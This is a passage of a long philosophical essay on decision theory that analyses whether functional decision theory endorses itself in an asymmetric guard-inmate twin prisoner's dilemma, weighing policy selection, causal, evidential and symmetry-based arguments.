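The same step deals with irrelevant differences between the twins, such as the wallpaper in their rooms. A policy can have separate entries for a guard who sees blue wallpaper and a guard who sees green, but the agent gains nothing by making those entries differ. Cooperating regardless of the wallpaper still earns 3.5 on average, so the agent doesn't need a prior rule about which details to ignore.

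Policy selection also removes the twins' reason to pay to avoid learning their roles. Twins who never learn their roles can only follow a policy that treats both roles alike, so they choose between the first and last rows of the table. Twins who learn their roles can follow either of those policies or two others. Their best policy is therefore at least as good, as long as nobody else behaves differently because the twins are informed.

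### The number of policies

An agent with k possible actions and n possible observation histories has kⁿ policies. Each twin has two actions and two histories, and therefore four policies. With two actions and ten histories, there are 1,024 policies. If a history consists of twenty yes-or-no facts, there are over a million possible histories, and the number of policies has over 300,000 digits. An agent that chooses an action after each observation still has to compare only two actions.

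For simplicity, Dai described his algorithm as a brute-force search, and he expected a real one to be cleverer. If each entry in a policy adds a separate amount to the total value, the agent can choose the entries one at a time and still find the best policy. With ten histories and two actions, this takes 20 evaluations instead of 1,024. The shortcut fails in the numbered-copies game, where the value of one copy's choice depends entirely on the other's.

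Yudkowsky and Soares concede that even equation (4) would be intractable with a realistic model of the world. They study ideal agents because they expect limited agents that approximate the theories to have similar strengths and weaknesses. That expectation is less secure for policy selection. An agent that can't survey all the policies might group similar histories together, which would probably be harmless in the twins' case. But it might instead fill in the policy's entries one at a time, in which case it would again be choosing separately for each observation.

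### What the agents must share

Dai said his fix is straightforward when all the agents already have the same source code and preferences. In the numbered-copies game, both copies want the same thing, the $20. The guard and the inmate also have the same source code, but once each cares only about its own payoff, the guard's best outcome is the inmate's worst. They therefore meet Dai's condition only if both still value policies as the agent did before it was copied.

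The copies also need to break ties in the same way. Suppose that copy 1 takes the first of two equally good policies in alphabetical order, while copy 2 takes the last. Copy 1 selects "A for number 1, B for number 2" and chooses A. Copy 2 selects "B for number 1, A for number 2" and also chooses A. Each has correctly carried out an optimal policy, but because both chose A, they get nothing. The guard-inmate dilemma has no tie for first place, so the twins avoid this failure, but other payoffs could produce a tie.

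Above all, both agents must actually follow the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related requirement for a variant theory, FDT′, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, and then imitates the best one. They point out that in Newcomb's problem, she must imagine both that she behaves differently and that the predictor foresees this. Likewise, a guard who considers "cooperate in both roles" must suppose that the inmate would follow it too. If the inmate instead reasons by equation (4), the guard cooperates alone and gets −4. The policy variable belongs upstream of both twins only if both take their actions from it.

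### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* draws a related distinction for plans. A plan is "rationally choosable" if an agent who was sure she would follow it could rationally settle on it in advance. It is "rationally implementable" if, at each point of choice, she could rationally do what it requires. Dynamic consistency is the principle that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable.

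Equation (4) violates this principle on Thompson's graph. Before the copying, the agent can choose to cooperate in both roles, but after the twins learn their roles, neither can implement that policy. Policy selection restores consistency because each twin makes the same comparison the agent would have made before the copying, with the same probabilities and payoffs. An agent who selects policies has no use for a binding commitment to cooperate, and so passes the test that Yudkowsky and Soares set for CDT.

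However, the method passes by construction, because it defines the right action as whatever the best plan assigns. The plan that is best in advance is therefore always implementable. A guard who already knows its role may still ask why it should keep to the plan. If the inmate cooperates, the guard gets 4 by cooperating and 6 by defecting, and the average calculated before the copying includes an inmate's payoff that this guard will never receive.

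## The case that defection is correct

Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) say the guard shouldn't keep to a plan just because it was best before the copying, since nothing the guard does affects the inmate's act. Defecting earns the guard 2 more points than cooperating if the inmate cooperates and 4 more if the inmate defects, so the guard doesn't need to know what the inmate will do.

### Defecting in a known role

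A twin has the same reason to defect before it learns its role as after. Suppose a twin must choose while it is equally likely to be the guard or the inmate. If the other twin cooperates, defecting is worth 5.5 on average and cooperating 3.5. If the other defects, defecting is worth −0.5 and cooperating −4.5. The gains from defecting are again 2 and 4 points. The roles change which choice is best under equation (4), but to a causal decision theorist the guard-inmate dilemma is the ordinary twin dilemma with slightly different payoffs.

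In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that each twin should confess in the ordinary case. He grants that twins who stay silent fare better, but counts this among the familiar situations in which it would be better to be irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance can't settle the matter, because every theory has its own version of dominance. But this reply doesn't help a guard who accepts Thompson's graph, because on that graph defecting also dominates by FDT's standard.

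### Binding both copies in advance

CDT gives different advice before the copying. Suppose the agent could install a device that would make both of its copies cooperate. Installing it would cause both copies' acts, so CDT counts the effects on both and, consistent with equation (4), recommends giving up as many as 4 points for the device. After the copying, a device in the guard's own head would control only the guard. The guard would lose 2 or 4 points by installing it, so CDT recommends refusing it.

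The recommendation from equation (4) also changes, but at a later stage. The table shows the commitment each method recommends at each stage, if the agent can make one. After the copying, a commitment binds only the twin that makes it. The middle column holds under Thompson's graph, and the last holds if the agent judges policies by their average payoff.

| When the agent commits itself | CDT | Equation (4) | Policy selection |
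|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| After the copying, before learning its role | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| After learning its role | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

CDT separates the best commitment from the best act, as it does in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce among the causal decision theorists who accept this. On this view, the agent hasn't changed its mind, because committing and choosing are different acts and the earlier commitment had more effects.

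### The arguments from precommitment and utility

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this separation in their discussion of the transparent Newcomb problem, and two of their arguments carry over to the twins. The argument from precommitment starts from the fact that a CDT agent with advance notice would bind herself. It adds the premise that if precommitting to something is rational, then so is predictably behaving as though one had. The behavior brings the money with or without a binding commitment. Such a commitment requires foresight and sometimes resources, so an agent who would behave that way without one is better off.

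A causal decision theorist denies the added premise. Installing the device makes both twins cooperate, whereas a guard who cooperates as though it had installed the device determines only its own action. The premise would follow if the guard's cooperation made the inmate cooperate too, but CDT's defenders deny that it does, and equation (4) on Thompson's graph implies that it does not.

The argument from utility is supposed to make the first argument persuasive. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents get more of what they want, so even a defender of CDT should be glad if their daughter follows FDT. They find it strange that the correct theory of rationality could be one that parents would hide from their children for the children's own good.

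### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Will MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, answers that this conflates the question of what makes an act right (a criterion of rightness) with the question of which method an agent should use (a decision procedure). In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who wants to win also follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Yudkowsky and Soares seem mostly to ask which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime. CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) are theories of which acts are right, so MacAskill thinks FDT is a different kind of theory.

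MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He has in mind people who will play repeatedly, or whose character others can detect. The guard and the inmate play once, in separate rooms, so his reasons don't apply to them directly. But the agent's disposition before the copying will shape what both copies do, so under his approach a disposition to cooperate would be right, although each copy would act wrongly when it cooperated.

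*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog posted on 29 June 2026, makes the same distinction. A decision theory is about what it is wise to do at the time of choosing. Which dispositions are useful and how to program an AI are separate questions. People who make unwise choices will do better if someone rewards them for it, but their choices are still unwise.

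Calling the disposition to cooperate rational and the act of cooperating irrational is awkward, because a deterministic agent can't acquire the disposition and then defect in the situation it covers. If the agent's copies would defect on reflection, it never had the disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the conflict by reserving the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory endorses. MacAskill can reply that he is evaluating the disposition and the act separately, and that a rational disposition can produce an irrational act. The two sides might agree about every payoff and causal effect and still disagree about this. Schwarz concedes, about a similar case, that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

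### What the test means for equation (4)

The distinction between acts and dispositions would protect both equation (4) and CDT. A defender could say that committing to cooperate is best before the copying, but defecting is best once the twins know their roles. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't say this without weakening their case against CDT, which also fails to endorse its own use.

Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily dismiss the dilemma as unfair. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem, not on which theory she uses. A mind reader who pays people for following EDT sets an unfair problem. The guard-inmate payoffs depend only on what the two copies do, just as in the ordinary twin dilemma, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a success for FDT. They also claim that FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable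 in fair problems", meaning that its followers wouldn't want to replace it, but on Thompson's graph, agents who follow equation (4) would want to replace it.

They could keep the test and replace equation (4) with the version that selects policies, or keep equation (4) and drop the test. If they drop the test, CDT's advice to bind oneself no longer counts against CDT. Causal decision theorists never accepted the test, so they don't have to choose.

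### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill also argues that an agent who always acts as she would have committed herself to act will sometimes do something absurd. In his example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

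According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's decision function returns "Left" when she sees the bomb, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb in Left. Let D be the dollar cost to her of burning to death. Returning "Left" has an expected cost of D ÷ 10²⁴, while returning "Right" costs almost exactly $100, so "Left" is better unless D exceeds $10²⁶. CDT and EDT both recommend Right, because she can see the bomb.

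FDT here violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring her should take the act that brings the most. Yudkowsky and Soares accept similar results. In one of their cases, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise cause $1,000,000 of damage, but targets only people she predicts will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing, even when the agent is holding the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

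Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, defends such choices as optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. He says that anyone stating a decision problem should have in mind a process that puts agents into it, and should judge the agents by how they do across the whole process. Another commenter noticed that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it takes Left. An agent who does see a bomb then knows that the predictor has erred, and updateless decision theory (UDT) also tells her to take Right. She and her simulation have different observations, much like the guard and the inmate.

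If the guard learned that the inmate had already cooperated, it would face a milder version of Bomb. It would be certain of getting 4 by cooperating or 6 by defecting, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires it to defect. Equation (4) also recommends defecting on Thompson's graph. Policy selection by average payoff recommends cooperating, because the twins' average is 3 points higher if the guard cooperates too. The version of FDT that passes the self-endorsement test therefore requires the guard to give up 2 points it could certainly have.

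### Which agents do better

The argument from utility assumes that FDT agents do better, but Schwarz points out that this depends on which agents are compared. Guards who defect do better than other guards who face the same inmate, while pairs of twins who both cooperate do better than other pairs. Schwarz thinks the second kind of comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime. He prefers to test a theory of choice by how its followers do across many decision problems, however those problems arose. By that test, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents, though he admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

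Even the engineer's answer depends on the environment. In 2022, Schwarz asked whether people should bind themselves to take one box in Newcomb's problem. He rejected the argument that one-boxers do better overall, since it assumes that the disposition makes a difference only in Newcomb problems. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 only to people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They exclude such cases as unfair but have no formal definition of fairness. MacAskill thinks that without such a definition, the claim that FDT does best in fair problems is a weak argument for FDT. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends the notion of fairness and argues that critics scrutinize no other theory this closely.

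Schwarz also describes a case where following FDT seems to make people worse off without anyone punishing them. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. If he follows CDT, he can remain childless and happy. A commenter objected that the story requires an endless line of fathers in the same position. Schwarz replied that the case is possible because he wasn't assuming perfect correlation.

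Twins can also be made to cooperate without changing their decision theory. Schwarz suggests building CDT agents who care about others. Suppose each twin adds w times the other's payoff to its own. If the inmate cooperates, the guard values cooperating at 4 + 3w and defecting at 6 − 5w, so it prefers to cooperate when w is more than 1/4. If the inmate defects, the values are −4 + 5w and −w, so the guard prefers to cooperate when w is more than 2/3. The inmate's thresholds are the same. With w above 2/3, cooperation therefore dominates for both twins, and CDT recommends it. This would be useful advice for someone designing the agents, but it changes the game, because the original payoffs no longer represent everything the twins value.

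### Supposing the impossible

The argument so far depends on FDT giving a recommendation at all. To compare options, a guard who follows FDT must suppose that their decision function returns an output it doesn't actually return. Critics doubt that this supposition has definite consequences.

Schwarz thinks the comparison with mathematicians, who reason about unproved conjectures, counts against FDT. In a proof that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the guard did the same with a false claim about its own output, it could conclude that the inmate would both cooperate and defect. The guard's beliefs under the supposition would also break the laws of probability, because it would still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the supposition is false.

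Seven years before the guard-inmate dilemma appeared, Schwarz raised another worry that applies to it. Suppose FDT returns one act in problem P and another in a different problem, P′. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes a different output in P can hold the output in P′ fixed. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of doing something else in another problem. In the dilemma, P is the guard's situation and P′ is the inmate's. If the guard can hold the inmate's output fixed, Thompson's graph is right and both twins defect. Otherwise, FDT might still recommend cooperation.

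MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Since the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he ends up with a world that has no atoms and nothing of value, which doesn't help him compare options. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that there is no fact about what other functions would return if one function returned something different. If so, FDT would recommend nothing in any case, since it relies on such facts everywhere. Thompson's derivation would then fail too, because FDT would no longer recommend that the guard defect.

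An obvious repair is to ask what the agent would expect if she *learned* that her algorithm returned a certain act. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take two boxes, and a predictor checks only for this gene and fills the opaque box if it is absent. If the agent learned that her algorithm takes one box, she would expect the opaque box to be full, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box. But FDT is supposed to ignore such correlations, as it does in the smoking lesion case.

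Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an FDT agent can decide without a general account of impossible suppositions. She only needs to answer narrower questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm returned something different, and people already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the imagined situations to notes on scratch paper, which can help with a decision without describing a possible world. This answer is more convincing for a predictor than for the twins, because the guard has to ask whether the inmate's output would change with its own, and people who draw different graphs disagree about that.

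They also argue that CDT has the same problem. A deterministic agent can take only one act, yet CDT has her imagine taking others. If she takes both boxes in front of a perfect predictor, she will say that she would have left with nothing had she taken one, which means imagining that the predictor made a mistake. Schwarz denies that CDT requires anything impossible, because when we imagine her taking one box, we imagine that her decision function returned that choice. Bentham's Bulldog adds that CDT doesn't hold fixed the initial conditions that led to her actual act.

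The complaint against CDT is stronger in the ordinary twin dilemma than in the guard-inmate dilemma. Two deterministic copies that receive the same input can't choose differently, so a CDT agent who imagines defecting against a cooperating twin is imagining an impossible outcome. But once the twins know their roles, a single function can return "defect" for the guard and "cooperate" for the inmate, so the guard can reason the same way and doesn't have to imagine an impossible outcome.

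### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

FDT also needs to distinguish systems that run the same algorithm from systems that merely behave alike. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one wouldn't, and omits it whenever an ordinary one would. The two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different algorithms if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks the answer depends only on how people interpret the display. This is less of a problem for exact copies, since any interpretation of one twin's workings fits the other's equally well.

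He also describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She doesn't run anyone's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. But one could imagine a series of predictors, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, ending with one who simulates the agent in full. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation to taking one box, which MacAskill finds implausible.

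Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which what the agent should do seems to depend on what she does. Another person is psychologically identical to her until a prisoner's dilemma starts, and then defects. It seems the agent should defect too. But if she does, the two have run the same algorithm, and under FDT she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they have run different algorithms, and she should have defected. The agent doesn't base her choice on the other person's, so the puzzle concerns what she has most reason to do, whether or not she knows it. The guard and the inmate are also identical until they learn their roles, and a guard deciding whether the inmate counts as running the guard's algorithm could face the same circularity.

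## Whether one twin's choice bears on the other's

To decide whether the inmate counts as running the same algorithm, the guard has to consider what each of its own options would mean for the inmate's choice. On Thompson's graph, the guard's choice has no bearing on the inmate's. Yet in *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* Thompson also writes that the inmate "will reason similarly and also defect". He therefore uses the twins' likeness to predict what the inmate will do, but gives it no weight when the guard compares cooperating with defecting.

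### Predicting the inmate and comparing options

These two treatments can be consistent. Suppose two students learn history from the same faulty textbook and sit the same exam in different rooms. The textbook explains both students' answers, so a student who remembers a wrong date from it can predict that the other will write it too. But neither answer depends on the other, so when she decides what to write, she should assume that writing a different date would leave the other student's paper unchanged.

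Thompson doesn't strictly need the prediction either, because the inmate defects by its own calculation. The remark about similar reasoning only lets him avoid writing the calculation out twice.

The difficulty is the guard's estimate, q, of how likely the inmate is to cooperate. The guard will put q near 0 if it concludes that it should defect, and near 1 if it concludes that it should cooperate. But when it calculates that defecting gains 4 − 2q points, it varies its own conclusion and holds q fixed. That method is right if the guard's conclusion is like the student's answer, but wrong if the conclusion is like a sum that two calculators are both working out. Yudkowsky and Soares require an agent to imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on her decision procedure's output. They deliberately leave open how she identifies those things, so their requirement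 doesn't settle which comparison fits the twins.

In an older line of argument, the match between the players is decisive. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) traces it to Anatol Rapoport, who argued that rational players in a symmetric game will choose the same action and therefore both cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called such reasoning superrationality. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, gives a short version in which each player knows that neither can cooperate alone, so each chooses between only the two matching outcomes. For the guard, these are worth 4 and 0.

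Rapoport's argument applies to games whose payoffs stay the same when the players trade places. The guard-inmate dilemma doesn't quite meet this condition, because a guard who became the inmate would get 3 for mutual cooperation instead of 4. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrational reasoning to games without this symmetry. A simpler step may be enough for the guard-inmate dilemma, since the two roles' payoffs differ only by a constant.

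### Why the two outputs match

Thompson defends his graph by pointing out that a function can, without contradiction, return one action for guards and another for inmates. This is true of functions in general, but the twins run one particular function, and it may be possible to prove that it returns the same action for both roles.

Adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs never changes which option has the highest expected payoff. The guard gets one extra point in every outcome, so if both twins assign the same probability q to the other cooperating, the same option is better in both roles.

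The twins would arrive at the same q. They have the same prior probabilities and the same graph. Swapping "guard" and "inmate" throughout their shared model, and moving the extra point to the other role, would give the model they started with. So whatever the guard can work out about the inmate, the inmate can work out about the guard by the same steps. FDT(guard) and FDT(inmate) are therefore equal, and someone can know this without knowing whether the shared answer is "cooperate" or "defect".

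The proof has three conditions. The role names must carry no other information, such as a hint that guards tend to be stricter. The agent must not use the names to break ties, and it must compare expected payoffs only with each other, not with a fixed standard. For example, an agent that refused any act that might lose it more than 4 points could cooperate as the guard, whose worst result is −4, but not as the inmate, whose worst result is −5.

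Such a proof can show that the calculators agree even when their inputs differ. A calculator that receives 6288 + 1048 must give the same answer as one that receives 1048 + 6288, because addition is commutative. Subtraction gives different answers for the two orders, but that is no reason to expect addition to do so.

It is unclear whether equality proved in this way amounts to dependence. Thompson, writing as jackmastermind, notes that if addition gave a different result only for 6288 + 1048, it would no longer be commutative. Similarly, a guard who imagines changing FDT(guard) but not FDT(inmate) is imagining a decision function that treats two equivalent problems differently. A guard who imagines changing both outputs keeps the symmetry but changes the function in two places. Either way, the guard imagines something false about its decision function, and equation (4) does not determine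 which false assumption to prefer.

Provable equality is not enough to establish dependence, however. A calculator that receives 2 × 3668 also displays 7336, but nobody would say that its display depends on the sum 6288 + 1048. One has to work out both results to learn that they agree, whereas one can prove that 6288 + 1048 equals 1048 + 6288 without working out either sum. This difference is a plausible way to distinguish dependence from coincidence, and it would count the twins' choices as dependent. It would not affect the other examples in the FDT paper, because no relabelling turns a full box into an empty one. But it is only a proposal and is not part of the published theory.

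A defender of FDT can treat the symmetry as a fact about how the twins reason in the guard-inmate dilemma, but should not make it a rule that every agent must ignore its label. In Dai's game with two numbered copies, both copies would choose the same letter under that rule and get nothing.

### Red and blue rooms

A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's 2026 essay attacking FDT gives the same kind of derivation. The commenter imagines playing a prisoner's dilemma from a red room while a twin plays from a blue one. The twin's program is also written in a different language, which differs from the commenter's only in that upper and lower case are swapped. The commenter aims to show, without appealing to statistical correlation, that the two will choose alike.

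The commenter starts by assuming that FDT cooperates in the red room, so there must be a computation trace, a step-by-step record of how FDT reached that output. Nobody could write out the whole trace, because it would have to include the reasoning about the trace itself, but one can still reason about it. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the trace would leave every step valid, so FDT also cooperates for an agent in the blue room whose twin is in the red room. Translating a program from one language to the other doesn't change what it does, so the twin cooperates as well. By the same reasoning, if FDT defects in the red room, the twin defects too. The commenter therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates.

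For the guard and the inmate, the exchange covers the role names and the extra point. Steps that compare expected payoffs are still allowed, for the reason already given. If the derivation is sound, the guard can derive what the inmate does from an assumption about its own output, instead of relying on judgment to draw an arrow between the two outputs.

The commenter's derivation is weakest against Schwarz's worry about impossible suppositions, since one of its two starting assumptions must be false and would imply a contradiction. The derivation uses only the symmetry between the twins and never reaches that contradiction. A complete version would have to explain why the agent may stop reasoning before reaching it.

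### Which differences an agent can set aside

The colors and the extra point are unusually easy to swap. *Meta-agentic Prisoner's Dilemmas*, another forum post, considers how far this kind of reasoning extends. In its terms, two agents make the symmetric or conjugate choice when their acts correspond after allowing for the difference between them.

Its example with different beliefs shows why the acts need not be identical. Two agents both want to help a sick village, but one thinks the disease is malaria and the other thinks it is bird flu. Each can give up 5,000 treatments for the disease it believes in so that the village gets 10,000 for the other disease. If both do this, the village ends up with 5,000 more treatments of each kind, which both agents consider better. The agents give up different drugs, but in the relevant sense they make the same choice, which is to cooperate.

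According to the post, an agent can reason this way when it can "cordon off" the difference from its decision procedure. The clearest case is two agents who start out identical and then see different evidence about the world. Each can ask what it would have done with the other's evidence. The guard and the inmate fit this description closely, because each has learned one fact since the copying and neither fact is about how to make decisions.

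The reasoning becomes doubtful when the twins' decision procedures differ. An agent who uses Bayesian statistics may have no clear answer to what it would have decided as a frequentist. It is similarly hard to say what one would have done with a different idea of fairness, or without being updateless. The post leaves these cases mostly unsolved. They limit the reply to Thompson, because "we are twins in different roles" supports a conclusion about the other's choice only if the role doesn't change the decision procedure. A guard whose training had changed how it weighs risks could no longer rely on that argument.

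The post also argues that an agent can easily suppose a different value for a digit of π too remote for anyone to calculate, because that digit neither follows from the agent's decision procedure nor affects it. Supposing that the third digit were 9 is much harder, because so many other calculations would change. The guard's output plainly results from its decision procedure, which the inmate also uses. By this standard, it is hard to see how the guard could suppose a different output for itself and be confident that the inmate's would stay the same.

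### The common cause

Thompson anticipates a weaker objection, that FDT(guard) and FDT(inmate) might both depend on some further computation, C. This would explain why their outputs match without making either depend on the other. He answers that C doesn't help the guard, because equation (4) requires intervening on FDT(guard), which cuts the arrow from C to FDT(guard).

This reads equation (4) correctly, but the connection is lost because the guard intervenes on its output. A guard who conditions on its output keeps the connection. It would treat "I cooperate" as something it has learned, and infer that C probably favors cooperation and that the inmate therefore probably cooperates too. So EDT recommends cooperation in the guard-inmate dilemma if the twins match closely enough, even though an EDT agent takes its role as known and counts only its own payoffs. The agent does not need to choose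 a complete policy for this calculation. It could also intervene on C itself, which is how the policy variable works.

Conditioning on one's own choice has a well-known problem. In the smoking case, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so the two are correlated through a common cause, as the twins' choices are. A theory that takes such correlations into account needs some other reason to recommend smoking.

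Defenders of EDT often use the tickle defense. An agent who notices her urge to smoke already has whatever evidence the urge gives her about the lesion, so smoking gives her no more. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a post that appeared no later than September 2022, relies on this defense. It argues that the agent should smoke when the defense's conditions hold, and doubts that she is really making a choice when they don't. However, the defense can also weaken the evidential link between the twins' choices, because if the guard could see its own inclination as clearly as the smoker sees hers, its act might give it no new evidence about the inmate.

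One can use the symmetry proof to reply to Thompson without giving up intervention. Suppose a model of a room has one variable for the temperature in Celsius and another for the temperature in Fahrenheit. Nobody can set one without changing the other, because both describe the same quantity. The rule about cutting arrows applies only to variables that could take their values separately. If FDT(guard) and FDT(inmate) are one answer under two descriptions, the model should have a single variable for both. The guard would then set that variable, and equation (4) would recommend cooperation as it stands. The symmetry proof already raised the question of whether they are one answer or two, and adding a common cause to the model doesn't help answer it.

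### How close the match must be

A guard who conditions on its act can put a number on the likeness it needs. Let p be the probability that the inmate's act matches its own, and let p be the same whichever option it chooses. Cooperating is then worth

4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4,

and defecting is worth

0 × p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 6p.

If p is the probability that the twin makes the same choice, the inmate's expected payoff is 3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5 from cooperating and −p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 6p from defecting. Cooperating is better when 14p > 10, so when p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

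This is a much more demanding threshold than the 0.5005 that Lewis's payoffs produce. In general, cooperation is better when

p ÷ (1 − p) > (T − S) ÷ (R − P).

The left side is the odds that the twins match. The numerator on the right is the payoff gap between defecting alone and cooperating alone, and the denominator is the payoff gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With Lewis's payoffs, the two gaps are almost equal. In the guard-inmate dilemma they are 10 and 4, so the guard needs odds better than 5 to 2.

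The table lists three ways the guard can suppose it has made a choice. In all three, it counts only its own payoffs.

| What the guard does | What it supposes about the inmate | Cooperate against defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets its output and treats the inmate's as separate | Cooperates with fixed probability q | 8q − 4 against 6q | Defect |
| Sets one output for both roles | Makes the same choice | 4 against 0 | Cooperate |
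| Conditions on its output | Matches with probability p | 8p − 4 against 6 − 6p | Cooperate if p > 5/7 |

In the evidential calculation, the constant difference in payoffs gives the guard and the inmate the same threshold for cooperating, so a shared estimate of how likely they are to match leads them to the same choice. Suppose instead that a guard who defects alone gets 12 rather than 6. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the guard's threshold rises to 16 ÷ 20, or 80%, while the inmate's stays at 5/7, or about 71%. If both think they match with probability 75%, the inmate cooperates and the guard defects. Their shared estimate is then misleading, because it ignores the reason that the difference in payoffs gives them to choose differently.

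Thompson's twins are deterministic, so if the symmetry proof holds, p is 1 and cooperation easily passes the test. Twins who choose partly at random are harder to analyze. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, derives a general rule for them. Two copies have the same chance of cooperating but may not know what it is. If an agent knows only that the chance is either 0% or 100%, it can infer the other's act from its own. If it already knows the exact chance, its own act gives it no further evidence about the other's, and EDT recommends defecting.

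Between those extremes, the result depends on the agent's prior beliefs. If the guard regards every chance of cooperating from 0% to 100% as equally likely, learning that it cooperated raises the probability that its twin cooperated to 2/3. This is just below 5/7, so the guard defects. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0% and 100%, which raises the probability to 3/4, so the guard cooperates. *A Case for Cooperation* also analyzes players whose random choices are correlated through a common cause, and finds that cooperation is optimal only in some cases.

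Conditioning has a further problem when a guard is already certain it will defect. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their equation for EDT leaves out any act with probability 0, because one can't condition on something impossible. The guard would then have no expected value for cooperating to compare with that of defecting. Conditioning recommends cooperation only while the guard is uncertain what it will do, so a twin who first accepts the argument for defection and becomes certain of its choice has no evidential reason to revisit it.

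### Twins who are only similar

Physical agents rarely follow an ideal decision theory exactly. They may estimate expected values from random samples, or use rules of thumb when a problem is too large. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that such approximations are enough to make an FDT agent defect, even in a symmetric game.

The post considers two agents who both try to follow an updateless theory but approximate it in different ways. Each does what the ideal theory recommends with a probability that depends on, for example, its computing power. Given the ideal recommendation, the agents' errors are independent. In the post's graph, each approximation is a separate variable with an arrow from the ideal theory. An agent who intervenes on its own approximation therefore doesn't change the other's, so it defects. An agent who conditions on its own approximation learns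 about the ideal theory and thus about the other agent, so it cooperates if the two approximations are similar enough.

One way to make "similar enough" precise is to suppose that each twin follows the ideal theory with probability e and otherwise does the opposite, and that each at first thinks the theory equally likely to recommend either act. The twins then match with probability e² + (1 − e)². With the guard-inmate payoffs, they cooperate if this probability exceeds 5/7, which it does when e is above about 83%. Twins who follow the theory 90% of the time match 82% of the time and cooperate, but at 80% they match only 68% of the time and defect.

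This calculation depends on the twins not knowing what the ideal theory recommends. A twin that knew would learn nothing about the other from its own act, because the remaining errors are independent. The post allows for this by requiring that nothing "screens off" the correlation. This requirement is awkward because it gets harder to meet as an agent better understands the theory it is trying to follow.

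An intervening agent might hope that the two approximations are in fact the same. Let s be the guard's probability that they are, in which case its choice determines the inmate's. If the approximations differ, the inmate cooperates with a fixed probability q. Cooperating is then better when

s ÷ (1 − s) > 1 − q/2.

The value of s must be above one third even if q is 1, and above one half if q is 0. According to the post, no realistic s would be large enough, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the connection between the twins' choices.

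The post considers other ways to save the intervening version. Both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, perhaps including the prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it elsewhere. But they would have to classify exactly the same problems as simple. They might also settle on an obvious shared method of approximating. This would make their choices more alike, which helps an agent who conditions, but an agent who intervenes would still need the methods to be identical. An agent with more computing power would also have to leave some of it unused to match a weaker one.

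Under a more ambitious repair, each agent acts as though it set the ideal theory's output and this partly affected the other agent's approximation of that theory. The post argues that this fails too, because an agent that sees itself as the ideal theory facing an approximation is no longer in the same position as its opponent. The agent expects its opponent to cooperate regardless of what the agent chooses, so it defects. The opponent reasons the same way and also defects.

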